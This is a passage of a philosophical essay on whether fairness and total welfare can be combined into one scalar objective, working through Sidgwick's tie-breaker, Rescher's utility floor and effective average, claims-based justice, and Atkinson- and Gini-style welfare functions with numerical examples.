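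Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that the observed choices fit preferences that vary but remain transitive. This dispute matters for psychology, but X, Y and Z form a cycle under the threshold rule whether or not anyone follows it.

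Because of the cycle, a committee that compares outcomes two at a time and keeps the winner can end up with any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first. If it starts with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y. Tversky adds the familiar objection that someone with cyclic preferences could pay a little for each exchange and end up with what he had at the start but less money.

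Tversky nevertheless doubts that such rules are always irrational. When comparisons are difficult, ignoring small differences may approximate a person's true preferences well, and people don't usually face choices arranged to exploit the approximation. This is a reasonable defence of the threshold as a rule of thumb.

Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one doesn't generally remove the cycles. Suppose a person compares two options by adding the advantage in total to the advantage in equality, after applying a function to each that gives small differences less than proportional importance. Tversky proved that, with two dimensions, such comparisons are always transitive only if both functions have the same shape, apart from a change of unit. The functions then cancel, and the choice depends on whether the difference in one dimension exceeds a fixed multiple of the difference in the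 other, so the person is again using a fixed weight.

### Bands and expected totals

Cycles disappear if the rule sorts totals into fixed bands and uses equality only to rank outcomes within the same band. With bands running from 10 up to 12 and from 12 up to 14, X and Y fall in the first band and Z in the second. Z therefore ranks first, followed by X and then Y. A single score can represent this ranking. For example, we can number the bands from lowest to highest and subtract *g*/(1 + *g*) from each outcome's band number.

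But the boundaries are arbitrary. If the bands run from 9 up to 11 and from 11 up to 13, Y and Z share the upper band and the ranking becomes Y, Z, X. Totals of 11.99 and 12.01 may fall into different bands, though nobody could notice the difference, while 12 and 13.9 may count as tied. The bands can also violate the weak Pareto principle. With the first set of bands, (5, 5) ranks above (5.9, 5.8) even though both people are better off in the second list. Both totals fall between 10 and 12, so the more equal list wins.

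Another approach is to choose the most equal outcome among those whose total is within 1 unit of the best available. This rule always picks an outcome, but its choice between two outcomes can depend on whether a third is available. From X, Y and Z it selects Y, because X's total is more than 1 unit below Z's. Without Z, it selects X.

Expected totals deal with uncertainty more directly. Someone who can assign probabilities to the possible totals can calculate an average for each option and compare the averages exactly. If the council's estimates of 1,000 for the library and 1,050 for the clinic are its averages, the clinic is better on present information, despite the wide margins of error. Comparing averages this way removes the threshold and the cycle. It also means that Sidgwick's appeal to equality would seldom apply, because exact ties between expected totals should be rare. If the council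 can't settle on precise probabilities, it will have a range of averages for each option and will again have to decide how to treat overlapping ranges.

Averaging also brings back the problem of representation, even when every possible total is a whole number. Suppose one option has a 90 per cent chance of (10, 2) and a 10 per cent chance of (10, 3). Its expected total is 12.1, so a rule that puts expected totals first ranks it above C, which offers 12 for certain. But averaging the whole-number score reverses that ranking, giving about 11.21 for the gamble and 12 for C. The scoring formula does not allow for totals between whole numbers, and expected totals can lie anywhere between them because probabilities vary continuously.

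### Two numbers in order

A pair of numbers can express the tie-breaking rule exactly. Each outcome is represented by its total and the negative of its gap, so C becomes (12, 0), A becomes (12, −8) and B becomes (10, 0). The rule compares the first numbers and uses the second to break ties. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, developed a general theory in which utility is a list of real numbers in dictionary order. The theory allows any kind of alternative but assumes that the ordering is transitive. Pairs therefore can't represent the threshold rule, which isn't transitive. With exact totals, X, Y and Z become (10, 0), (11, −3) and (12, −6), and the ranking is Z, Y, X.

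Pairs can also rank options whose outcomes depend on chance. In the standard theory of expected utility, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derive a single utility number from four conditions on preferences between lotteries. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. The fourth, continuity, requires that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

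The tie-breaking rule violates continuity. It ranks C above A and A above B, so continuity requires some mixture of C and B to be exactly as good as A. No such mixture exists. If the chance of C is *p*, the expected total of the mixture is 10 + 2*p*. When *p* is less than 1, this total is below A's 12, so the mixture is worse than A. When *p* is 1, the mixture is just C, which is better than A.

Shakerinava and colleagues describe a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954, which keeps the first three conditions and drops continuity. The result is an ordered list of expected utilities, in which the first entry where two options differ decides between them. A person who wants to put total welfare first can therefore make coherent choices under uncertainty without a single utility number. The theorem also bears on the dispute over whether learning systems need several reward signals. In that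 dispute, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites the impossibility of turning a lexicographic ordering into a scalar.

Because a tie-breaking principle gives up continuity, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a slightly higher total, with no chance of a lower one, outweighs any improvement in equality. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that ordered objectives are appropriate only when nobody would trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

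We can also write the pair as one expression if we allow numbers outside the reals. Rizza studies utility functions that represent lexicographic orderings and take values in number systems without the Archimedean property. The real numbers have this property, which means that enough copies of any positive quantity will exceed any other quantity. An infinitesimal is positive but so small that no whole number of copies reaches 1. If ε is infinitesimal, the expression total − ε*g* ranks outcomes exactly as Sidgwick's rule does. But it isn't a scalar objective in the usual sense, and it amounts to keeping two numbers separately.

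### Agents with finite precision

No person or computer distinguishes infinitely many welfare levels, so the proof doesn't prevent an actual agent from using one number. Suppose levels run from 0 to 100 in steps of one hundredth. Let *T* be the total and *k* the gap, both counted in hundredths. The gap is never more than 10,000, so 10,001 × *T* − *k* ranks outcomes exactly as the rule does. C scores 12,001,200, A scores 12,000,400 and B scores 10,001,000. This combines two numbers into one, just as 9:40 can be written as 580 minutes after midnight. The combined number needs enough digits to hold both the total and the gap. If the agent rounds it too heavily, it loses the information about equality first.

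No such formula is permanent, though, for the reason given in the proof. In the current formula, a unit of gap counts for 1/10,001 of a unit of total. If measurement improves to thousandths, the list (12.001, 0) becomes possible, and the formula ranks it below (6, 6), contrary to the rule. A new weight of 1/100,001 would correct this, but only until the next improvement. Someone who knows all the available outcomes in advance can choose a weight that works for those outcomes, but no single weight works for every possible outcome.

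How an agent handles its limited precision matters more in practice than the proof. If it treats two totals as equal whenever they are close, it can reproduce the cycle of X, Y and Z at a smaller scale. If it first rounds each total to the nearest hundredth, it sorts totals into fixed bands, which are consistent. Any violation of the Pareto principle then loses less than a hundredth of a unit of total welfare, but equality will rarely decide anything. Wider bands would let equality decide more often but allow larger losses in total welfare.

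## Rescher on combining goals

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1928–2024) thought fairness should count even when outcomes differ in total welfare. In *Distributive Justice* (1966), he argues that utilitarianism needs additional principles for distributing welfare, and proposes a minimum for everyone and a penalty for inequality. The penalty yields a single score for each outcome. In later work he doubts that people can reduce competing goals to a single measure.

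Rescher says in a 2023 preface that social justice has to protect the weak and also challenge the able, and that this takes "the coordination of many gears that often do not mesh smoothly". The quotation is taken from Gordon (2024), *Moderation in the Pursuit of Justice Is a Virtue*, rather than from the preface itself.

### Two factors in one slogan

Utilitarians often summarise their aim as "the greatest good of the greatest number". Rescher calls this a two-factor criterion, because the greater good and the greater number can favour different outcomes. Gilbert's (1973) dissertation, *Utilitarianism and distributive justice*, which defends John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism against Rescher, reproduces Rescher's example of two ways to divide units of utility among three people.

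| Scheme | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| II | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Scheme II produces the greater good, but Scheme I is better for the greater number, since two people do better under it and only one does worse. So we can't use the slogan to choose between them.

A utilitarian can reply that "the greatest number" was never meant as a separate factor. On a reading that Gilbert reports, the phrase only ensures that everyone affected is counted in the total, which makes Scheme II the better choice. This reading answers Rescher, but it leaves the slogan with no principle of distribution.

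Taking "the greatest number" literally causes a further problem, even when totals tie. The lists (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) all total 6. Two of the three people do better in the first list than in the second, two do better in the second than in the third, and two do better in the third than in the first. Ranking the lists by how many people do better therefore produces a cycle, which no scalar objective can represent.

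Gilbert objects that Rescher offers a false choice. If the ten units are divisible, each person can have 3⅓, and if they are not, the three people can draw lots for the tenth. That is sensible advice when such options exist, but it doesn't rank the two schemes. If Schemes I and II are the only options, Gilbert chooses Scheme I, because Scheme II violates two people's equal rights to the goods. This adds a premise about rights that the slogan does not contain.

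### The utility floor

An outcome can serve both the greater good and the greater number and still seem unjust. Suppose three people's utilities could change from (4, 4, 4) to (7, 7, 0). The total rises from 12 to 14 and two of them gain, but the third loses everything. Rescher thinks that real deprivation offends our sense of justice more seriously than inequality does. He therefore adds a principle of "catastrophe-prevention", which sets a utility floor below which nobody should fall.

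With a floor of 4, outcome A = (10, 2) is unacceptable because Karl is at 2. B = (5, 5) and C = (6, 6) both meet the floor, and C has the higher total. Without C, applying the floor would mean choosing B over A and losing 2 units of total welfare, which never happens under Sidgwick's tie-breaker.

The floor alone doesn't settle what to do when some people will fall below it whatever happens. Rescher says that justice requires keeping the number of people in genuine deprivation as small as possible. One way to turn this into a complete ranking is to compare the number of people below the floor first, and then the totals. This is a lexical priority, yet a single number can represent it. If *N* is the number of people below the floor and *T* is the total, assumed never to be negative, the score is *T*/(1 + *T*) − *N*. The fraction never reaches 1, so a higher total can't make up for an extra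 person in deprivation. C scores 0.92, B scores 0.91 and A scores −0.08. The proof about tie-breakers doesn't apply here because *N*, which has priority, is a whole number, and *T*, which is continuous, comes second.

Counting people below a line can conflict with the transfer principle. Suppose three people have welfare levels of (1, 3.5, 10) and the floor is 4. Moving half a unit from the worst-off person to the second produces (0.5, 4, 10). The total is still 14.5 and the number of people below the floor falls from two to one, so the transfer ranks as an improvement, although welfare has moved from a worse-off person to a better-off one. This ranking may be right if the floor marks bare survival. Rescher refers to a case from the philosopher John Hospers in which dividing scarce food equally would leave nobody with enough to live on. The argument for such a transfer is much weaker when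 the floor is an arbitrary point on a continuous scale.

Rescher also raises the floor as a society gets richer, from what people need to survive to what they need for a reasonably pleasant life. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks how to choose such a minimum and adjust it to changing circumstances. He suggests that someone who sets it by judgement in each case might unknowingly be following another principle, perhaps his own difference principle, which favours arrangements that do most for the prospects of the least favoured. He admits that the person's judgements might also fit some other standard, but he considers the theory unfinished until we know what determines the minimum.

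### The effective average

The floor does not limit inequality above it. With a floor of 4, (4, 20) and (12, 12) count as equally good because both meet the floor and total 24. Rescher's "effective average" is more sensitive to distribution because it subtracts a penalty for inequality from average welfare. Rawls describes it as the average less "some fraction (or multiple)" of the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each person's welfare and the average.

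Writers on Rescher often give the fraction as one half, though Rawls's account does not specify it:

effective average = mean − ½ × standard deviation

In A, the mean is 6 and each person is 4 units from it, so the standard deviation is 4. In B and C, the standard deviation is zero.

| Outcome | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

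With two people, the standard deviation is half the gap between them. The effective average is therefore half the earlier weighted score, total − *w* × gap, with *w* = ½. It ranks B above A because *w* is greater than ¼.

The formula always satisfies the transfer principle, because a transfer leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the standard deviation. But it can violate the Pareto principle. If ten people are all at level 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them then rises to 11 and the others stay at 1, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 3, so the effective average falls from 1 to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, although nobody is worse off.

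In this case, the effective average violates only the strong Pareto principle, because nine people gain nothing. With a small change to the case, it violates the weak principle too. If the other nine each rise to 1.01 while the tenth rises to 11, everyone gains, but the effective average is still only about 0.51.

Choosing a smaller fraction does not remove the problem. Suppose *n* people start at the same level and one of them gains *d*. The mean rises by *d*/*n*, and the standard deviation rises from zero to *d*√(*n* − 1)/*n*. If the formula subtracts a fraction *k* of the standard deviation, the score falls whenever *k*√(*n* − 1) is greater than 1. This happens in any group of more than five people when *k* is one half, and in any group of more than 101 when *k* is one tenth. For any positive *k*, one person's gain lowers the score if the population is large enough.

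An egalitarian might accept that the new outcome is worse in one respect, since one person now has eleven times as much as everyone else. The effective average, however, implies that it is worse overall. This is a serious objection to Rescher's formula, but not to every penalty for inequality, because other formulas avoid the conflict with Pareto.

Rawls objects to the weight, asking how we are to select the fraction and whether it should change as the average rises. With a fraction of one half, B beats A by 5 to 4, but with one fifth, A beats B by 5.2 to 5. People who agree that both a higher average and a more equal distribution are desirable can still disagree about the fraction, and Rawls concludes that they have not agreed on very much. Only an option that is better on both counts is clearly preferable.

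The difference principle needs no such weight, but it is precise because it rules out trading the position of the least favoured against anyone else's gains. Applied to welfare levels, it ranks (5, 5) above (1,000, 4.99), as leximin does. Someone who finds that ranking absurd has a reason to accept a weight, even if they can't say exactly what it should be.

### The merits of a car

In later work, Rescher moves from justice to the general problem of evaluating things with several merits. His usual example is a car. In *Homo Optans*, Rescher (2001) observes that nobody can design a perfect one, because speed, safety, reliability and economy compete. It would be ridiculous to build a supremely safe car with a top speed of two miles per hour, or one that costs very little to run but is usually in the repair shop.

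Competition between merits does not rule out a scalar objective. Suppose we rate cars from 0 to 10 for speed and safety, and score them by the square root of the ratings' product. A perfectly safe car that barely moves might get 0.1 for speed and 10 for safety, for a score of 1. A car rated 5 for each would score 5. If we averaged the ratings instead, the slow car would come out ahead, 5.05 to 5. Rescher's example therefore counts against adding merits with fixed weights, but not against other formulas.

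Rescher (2017) argues in *Evaluative selection in multimerit situations* that no single way of combining merits suits every case and that the right method depends on the context. Speed presumably matters more in an ambulance than in a school bus. A single score can reflect this too, as long as the function takes the vehicle's use as an input along with its ratings.

Weights can also vary with the amounts at stake. *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism* (Simmons, 1986) describes a person choosing between a situation with less suffering and one with less injustice. Simmons thinks it unlikely that either consideration would always outweigh the other. The person would ask how much less suffering and how much more injustice one situation contains, and could then reach an overall preference. An objective that follows these judgements would have no fixed exchange rate between suffering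 and injustice, but it could still give each situation one number.

Context causes more trouble when it includes the other available options. Under the earlier rule of choosing the most equal outcome within 1 unit of the best total, adding a third option could reverse the choice between two outcomes. A score that depends only on the outcome being scored cannot reproduce such reversals.

According to McConnell (1989), in *Review of Ethical Idealism, by Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher's *Ethical Idealism* (1987) makes the stronger claim that rational choice does not consist in maximising utility, because that would require converting all ends into a single measurable good. We can measure a car's top speed and its running costs separately, but Rescher thinks these merits have no common scale. He concludes that preferability is not transitive and that a rational person must harmonise several goods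 that sometimes conflict. McConnell criticises other parts of the book but calls this critique excellent.

The same difficulty may arise within happiness. Simmons argues that pleasure and suffering do not belong on the same scale, so "more pleasure" and "less suffering" are separate considerations that we have to weigh against each other when they conflict. If he is right, a utilitarian who rejects every principle of fairness still has two goals to combine.

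### From trade-offs to a number

Sidgwick would reply that we need a common standard even if one is hard to find. In Book III, chapter XIV of *The Methods of Ethics*, he considers the view that things such as truth, beauty and freedom are ultimate goods alongside happiness. He says that anyone who holds this view must be able to compare these goods with one another and with happiness, because in practice we have to decide how far to pursue each one when doing so will cause pain. Likewise, someone who values fairness for its own sake must decide how much happiness to give up for it.

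The political theorist Brian Barry suggested a way to meet this demand without finding a common unit. Economists describe a shopper's tastes with indifference curves, each of which joins the combinations of grapes and potatoes that the shopper likes equally. The shopper doesn't have to believe that grapes and potatoes both contain some third substance. Barry thought that we could describe trade-offs between equity and efficiency in the same way.

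If the trade-offs are complete, transitive and continuous, they always yield a scalar objective. Continuous here means that a ranking never reverses abruptly when the options change by tiny amounts. The construction is easiest to see if we rate policies from 0 to 10 for efficiency and equity and assume that more of either is better:

1. Line up the policies with equal ratings, from (0, 0) to (10, 10).
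2. Take a policy with unequal ratings, such as (8, 2). It is better than (0, 0) and worse than (10, 10). Completeness lets us compare it with every policy on the line, and continuity guarantees that it ties with one of them. Suppose that this is (4, 4).
3. It can't tie with a second policy on the line, because policies higher up are better and those lower down are worse. Give (8, 2) the number 4.
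4. Number every other policy in the same way. If one of them gets 5, it ties with (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4), which ties with (8, 2). By transitivity, it is better than (8, 2).

The numbers therefore represent the ranking. Debreu proved a more general result that does not assume that more of each goal is better.

The construction uses only judgements about which policies are better and which tie, so it doesn't need a common unit of goodness. Rescher's observation that merits have no common denominator therefore does not by itself rule out a single score. To rule one out, he has to deny completeness, transitivity or continuity. On McConnell's account, he denies transitivity.

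That denial is hard to defend if it allows cycles. Three cars rated (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) for speed, safety and economy would form a cycle if we always preferred the car that was better on more counts. It seems more reasonable to give up that method of comparison than to accept that each car is worse than another.

Rescher's examples fit more naturally with a denial of completeness. Suppose someone compares A = (10, 2) with B = (5, 5) and cannot say that either is better. If A and B are tied, a small improvement to A should make it better than B. But when we raise both people in A by a tenth of a unit, to (10.1, 2.1), the person may still be unable to say which is better. We can describe this either as a set of ties that are not transitive or as a gap in the person's ranking, in which case A and B never tied.

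The second description preserves more of ordinary reasoning, because "better than" remains transitive. It also has a simple model. Suppose the person is sure only that *w*, the weight on equality in total − *w* × gap, lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and calls one outcome better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. C is better than both A and B. A scores from 8 to 11.2 and B scores 10, so neither is better than the other. Improving A to (10.1, 2.1) changes its range to 8.2 to 11.4, which still includes B's score.

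Gaps in the ranking also create a problem. A person who starts with (10.1, 2.1) may exchange it for B, since neither is better, and then exchange B for A for the same reason. Ruth and Karl both end up with less than they started with. The person can avoid this by remembering earlier choices and refusing the last exchange, but then the decision depends on past choices as well as on the merits of the options.

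Gordon quotes Rescher as favouring, in practice, procedures that avoid plainly unacceptable outcomes over attempts to find the best one. This advice fits a utility floor, which excludes A and leaves B and C. But used alone, it would let someone settle for B when C was available, so it needs at least the Pareto principle to choose among the acceptable outcomes.

### Justice as respect for claims

So far, fairness has concerned only the pattern of welfare levels. Rescher thinks this leaves out the essential part of distributive justice, which is what people have a claim to. In *Distributive Justice* he cites Herbert Spencer's objection to the formula "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Spencer asked whether an idle or criminal person should receive as much as an industrious or virtuous one.

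Rescher lists seven principles that different writers have treated as the basis of just shares. These are equality, need, ability or achievement, effort and sacrifice, productive contribution, the common good, and the scarcity of a person's services relative to demand. He faults each for excluding the others. His own "Canon of Claims" requires treating people according to their legitimate claims, ideally by giving them shares in proportion to those claims.

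His later book *Fairness*, which Gordon discusses, concludes from this that inequality is unfair only among people whose claims were equal to begin with. The winner of a race can fairly get a prize when the losers get none, and a ship's captain can fairly earn more than the cabin boy because he has more responsibility.

Two outcomes with the same welfare list can therefore differ in justice. Suppose Ruth and Karl produce something together, work is the only source of claims, and 12 units of welfare are available. If they did equal work, C = (6, 6) gives both what they are due. If Ruth did three quarters of the work, the proportional shares are (9, 3), and C gives Karl 3 units that are due to Ruth. A welfare function gives C the same score in both cases, so a scalar objective would also need to take the work as an input.

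The Canon of Claims gives little guidance on which claims are legitimate or how to weigh them. Ruth may have a claim based on effort, while Karl, who is ill, has one based on need. Rescher concedes that where claims come from is among the hardest questions in ethical theory, and Gilbert complains that the canon is too abstract to settle conflicts.

The philosopher Jan Narveson, who reviewed the book in *Nicholas Rescher. Distributive justice* (1967), questions one of these sources of claims, merit, in *Morality and Utility*. Gilbert quotes his argument that there is no general quality of merit, only particular kinds such as athletic, ditch-digging and moral merit, which people have different reasons for rewarding. If he is right, we cannot add up Ruth's and Karl's merits and divide welfare in proportion to them.

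Narveson also thinks it pointless to discuss whether a distribution is just before asking whether anybody has a right to the goods. If a millionaire gives a hundred thousand dollars to one beggar and nothing to the next, he commits no injustice, because neither had a right to the money. Narveson agrees with Rescher that claims come before patterns, but he goes further, since in his view (10, 2) is no less just than (6, 6) when nobody has a prior claim.

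Gilbert tries to justify claims on utilitarian grounds. He interprets Mill as holding that people have rights to whatever everyone needs to pursue happiness, above all life and liberty, because recognising such rights promotes the general happiness. Rescher's other principles are then means to that end. For example, a society short of food may pay productive farmers more if this helps to feed everybody. On this view, justice needs no independent principle, and the utility floor already follows from the right to life.

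But Gilbert defends this theory by denying that we know enough to compare degrees of happiness. He also holds that justice overrides any act that merely makes people happier. In practice, his agent follows rules about rights and has no total to maximise. The theory may be a good account of Mill, but it abandons the single number and so avoids the problem of combining two aims in one.

### When respecting claims makes everyone worse off

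Adding claims to a scalar objective seems easy. We might score an outcome as its total welfare, plus 1 if it respects people's claims.

| Welfare list | Claims respected? | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Yes | 10 | 11 |
| (5.2, 5.2) | No | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The first outcome gets the higher score, although Ruth and Karl are both better off in the second and prefer it. The objective therefore violates the weak Pareto principle.

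Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard scholars of law and economics, published the general form of this argument in 2001. Suppose an objective gives different scores to two outcomes with the same welfare list, and everyone in the lower-scoring outcome then gets slightly more of something they all want. If the objective responds to such changes without jumping, a small enough increase leaves that outcome's score below the other's, although everyone is better off in it. The argument holds whatever the size of the bonus for respecting claims. With a bonus of only 0.01, (5, 5) with claims respected scores 10.01, while (5.004, 5.004) without claims respected scores 10.008.

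Kaplow and Shavell conclude that we should assess policies only by their effects on people's welfare. This view allows a concern for equality, but it gives desert, promises and rights no weight beyond their effects on welfare.

Hockett, in *Minding the Gaps*, calls the contrast between fairness and welfare a "crude category error", because welfare is one of the things a society might distribute. This is reasonable as a point about language, since someone can ask for a fair distribution of welfare without choosing between the two. But even if we accept it, an objective that adds a point for respecting claims still gives a higher score to the outcome that is worse for both people.

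Another reply is that people often care about being treated fairly. But both people are still better off at 5.2, because the welfare levels already include any resentment about unfair treatment, as they did in the case against Sidgwick's tie-breaker.

I think many defenders of rights would say a better reply is that people can give up their claims. If Ruth and Karl both agree to move from (5, 5) to (5.2, 5.2), the move no longer violates anyone's claim, and the second outcome earns the extra point as well. Real consent therefore removes the conflict, but this reply does not cover a government that ignores their claims without asking, even if it correctly predicts that both will gain. A defender of claims may hold that the government has acted unjustly, and that the Pareto principle is too simple because it depends only on the levels people end up with.

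Rescher himself separates fairness from preference in such cases. In an example Gordon quotes from *Fairness*, three people with equal claims share three mysteries, three histories and three romantic novels. A strictly fair division gives each person one book of each type. But if each prefers a different type, they would all rather have the three books of their favourite type. Suppose a book of someone's favourite type is worth 3 units of welfare to them and any other book is worth 1. The strictly fair division then gives each person 5 units, and the division by taste gives each person 9.

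Economists have called the second division "superfair". Rescher answers that this label changes the topic, because fairness concerns shares in proportion to claims and not how much people enjoy what they get. On this view, a score for respecting claims measures only how fair an outcome is, while the Pareto principle concerns which outcome is better overall. The two can rank outcomes differently without contradiction, but somebody still has to choose how to divide the books.

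Rescher had already accepted in *Distributive Justice* that an "unfair" distribution is superior when its unfairness "pays for itself" by bringing greater advantage to all. If we take this to cover every gain that everyone shares, however small, claims can never outweigh such a gain, but they can still decide between outcomes with the same welfare list.

This position is consistent, but no single number can express it if claims matter at every level of welfare. Among equal lists such as (5, 5) and (6, 6), any shared gain comes first and claims only break ties, so the proof about Sidgwick's tie-breaker also applies. Rescher therefore has to deny continuity. Leaving some lists unranked would not help, because his two judgements already settle all these comparisons.

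## Functions that weigh the total against its distribution

Sidgwick's tie-breaking rule is hard to express as a single number because it never gives up any total welfare for equality. A rule that trades total welfare for equality at definite rates avoids this problem. Economists have developed several kinds of welfare function that make such trades.

One kind of function adds up a concave function of each person's welfare (one that rises by less with each additional unit, such as the square root). Another, the Nash welfare function, multiplies everyone's welfare levels together. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of gains to solve bargaining problems. A third averages the levels but gives more weight to people who rank lower. Its best-known version is the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

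| Outcome | Sum of square roots | Product | Mean × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 2) | 4.58 | 20 | 4 |
| B = (5, 5) | 4.47 | 25 | 5 |
| C = (6, 6) | 4.90 | 36 | 6 |

All three functions rank C first. When welfare levels are positive, they also satisfy the transfer principle and the strong Pareto principle. The square-root function ranks A above B, and the other two do the reverse.

Suppes (1977), in *The Distributive Justice of Income Inequality*, defines the Gini index using the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the worst-off *x* per cent of people against *x*. With perfect equality the curve is a diagonal line, and otherwise it lies below the diagonal. The index is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal. In A, the worse-off half of the population holds 2 of the 12 units. The area under the curve is 1/3 and the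 area under the diagonal is 1/2, so the area between them is 1/6 and the index is 1/3. Suppes notes that economists have raised many objections to the Gini index, but he uses it partly because so much published data comes in that form.

The Gini function is easier to understand as a set of weights. With two people, the worse-off person's level gets a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person's gets 1/4, so A scores 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. With three people, the weights are proportional to 5, 3 and 1, and larger groups use more odd numbers in the same way. For two people, the Gini function gives the same scores as Rescher's effective average, but the Gini function never conflicts with Pareto. In the earlier case where one of ten people rises from 1 to 11, it rises from 1 to 1.1, because even the best-off person has a small positive weight.

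### The equal equivalent

A score of 4.58 means little by itself. The British economist Anthony Atkinson made such scores easier to interpret by converting them back into ordinary levels. The equal equivalent of a list is the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual list. For A and the square-root function, the calculation has two steps:

1. The average of √10 and √2 is about 2.288.
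2. The level whose square root is 2.288 is about 5.24.

The function therefore gives (10, 2) the same score as (5.24, 5.24). As long as the population stays the same, the equal equivalent ranks outcomes in the same order as the original score, because a higher average of square roots always gives a higher equal equivalent.

A's mean is 6, so Ruth and Karl could give up 0.76 units each on average in return for perfect equality, and the outcome would be no worse. Atkinson's measure of inequality expresses this loss as a fraction of the mean:

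inequality = 1 − (equal equivalent ÷ mean)

For A, this is 1 − 5.24/6, or about 0.13. Rearranging the definition gives

equal equivalent = mean × (1 − inequality)

Multiplying both sides by the number of people replaces the mean with the total. The single score is then total welfare reduced by a percentage that depends on how unequally people share it.

This equation is true by definition, so it can't show that a function started out as a combination of two aims. It is still informative because the two factors can vary separately. In Atkinson's family of functions, doubling everyone's welfare doubles the mean and leaves inequality unchanged, so the welfare distributions (10, 2) and (20, 4) are equally unequal.

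In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin compares a population at levels 20 and 10 with one at 2,000 and 1,000. He finds it hard to deny that the inequality is worse in the second, where the gap is 990 units larger, even if the second outcome is better overall. Atkinson's measure rates the two as equally unequal, so an egalitarian who agrees with Temkin can still use an equal equivalent but needs a different function to calculate it.

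### How averse to inequality?

Atkinson's family of functions has one parameter, ε, which sets the degree of inequality aversion. Each person at level *w* contributes *w*^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) to the sum, or the logarithm of *w* when ε is 1. When ε is 0, the function is the total. At 0.5 it ranks outcomes by the sum of square roots, and at 1 it ranks them by the product of the levels, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product. As ε grows without limit, the equal equivalent approaches the level of the worst-off person.

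| ε | Equal equivalent of A | Inequality in A | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.24 | 0.13 | A |
| 0.65 | 5.00 | 0.17 | about equal |
| 1 | 4.47 | 0.25 | B |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.44 | B |
| no limit | 2 | 0.67 | B |

B's equal equivalent is always 5, so B ranks above A once A's equal equivalent falls below 5, which happens at a value of ε just above 0.65. C ties with A for first when ε is 0 and ranks first alone at every higher value.

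The parameter ε determines how much welfare can be lost in a transfer that is still worthwhile. In Atkinson's family, a small gain to someone at level *w* counts in proportion to 1/*w*^ε, so a gain to Karl at level 2 counts 5^ε times as much as the same gain to Ruth at level 10. Taking a small amount from Ruth is worthwhile if Karl receives at least 45 per cent of it when ε is 0.5, 20 per cent when ε is 1, and 4 per cent when ε is 2.

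According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), the great merit of Atkinson's method is that it makes the value judgements explicit and attributes them to a hypothetical independent judge. The judge still has to choose a value of ε, and Atkinson's *On the measurement of inequality* (1970) found that the ranking of countries by income inequality depends heavily on that choice.

Derek Parfit thinks such choices rest on judgement alone. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), he asks when it would be better for everyone to be at 150 than for half to be at some level *N* and half at 200. He thinks someone who values both equality and total welfare may find this hard to answer when *N* is between, say, 120 and 150, and has "no principled way" to decide how much each value matters. Each function sets an exact threshold for *N* above which the unequal outcome is better, about 107 for square roots,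 112.5 for the product and 133 for the Gini function. These thresholds depend on the choice of function, so they don't answer Parfit's doubt.

A person can at least check whether her judgements are consistent. If she thinks A and B are equally good, which implies an ε of about 0.65, she must also think (1,000, 1) is about as good as 175 for each person. If that seems far too generous to the unequal outcome, she has to revise her view of A and B or choose a function outside Atkinson's family.

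Another proposal is to infer aversion to inequality from people's aversion to risk in their own lives. John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that the two must match under certain premises about lotteries. But the economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Broome quotes, objected to letting "the tastes of individuals for gambling" decide how a society distributes its income. Someone may take risks with her own welfare and still object to others being worse off than she is.

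Choosing ε is sometimes unnecessary because every increasing concave function ranks two distributions the same way. *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* (Trannoy and Weymark, 2007) uses the name Kakwani–Shorrocks theorem for the result that identifies these cases. For populations of equal size, the test compares the level of the worst-off person in each distribution, then the total for the two worst-off, and so on up to the whole population. If one distribution's total is at least as high as the other's at every stage, it is at least as good according to all of these functions. If each distribution has a higher total at some stage, the functions disagree.

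| Outcome | Worst-off person | Both people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 12 |

C is at least as high as A and B in both columns. B is higher than A in the first column and lower in the second, so the choice between them depends on the function.

### Priority for the worse off

A concave function can express a concern that doesn't depend on comparing people. On Parfit's Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares this to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe than people lower down but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a benefit to Karl matters more because his level is low, regardless of Ruth's.

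Parfit contrasts this with the egalitarian view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. He imagines two groups unaware of each other, with half of the world's population at 100 and half at 200. Someone might think it better for everyone to be at 140, although the average would be lower. The inequality can't cause envy or domination between the groups, so an egalitarian has to say it is bad in itself. A believer in priority can reach the same verdict by giving enough extra weight to gains at low levels. With ε at 2, for example, the equal equivalent of the unequal world is about 133, below 140.

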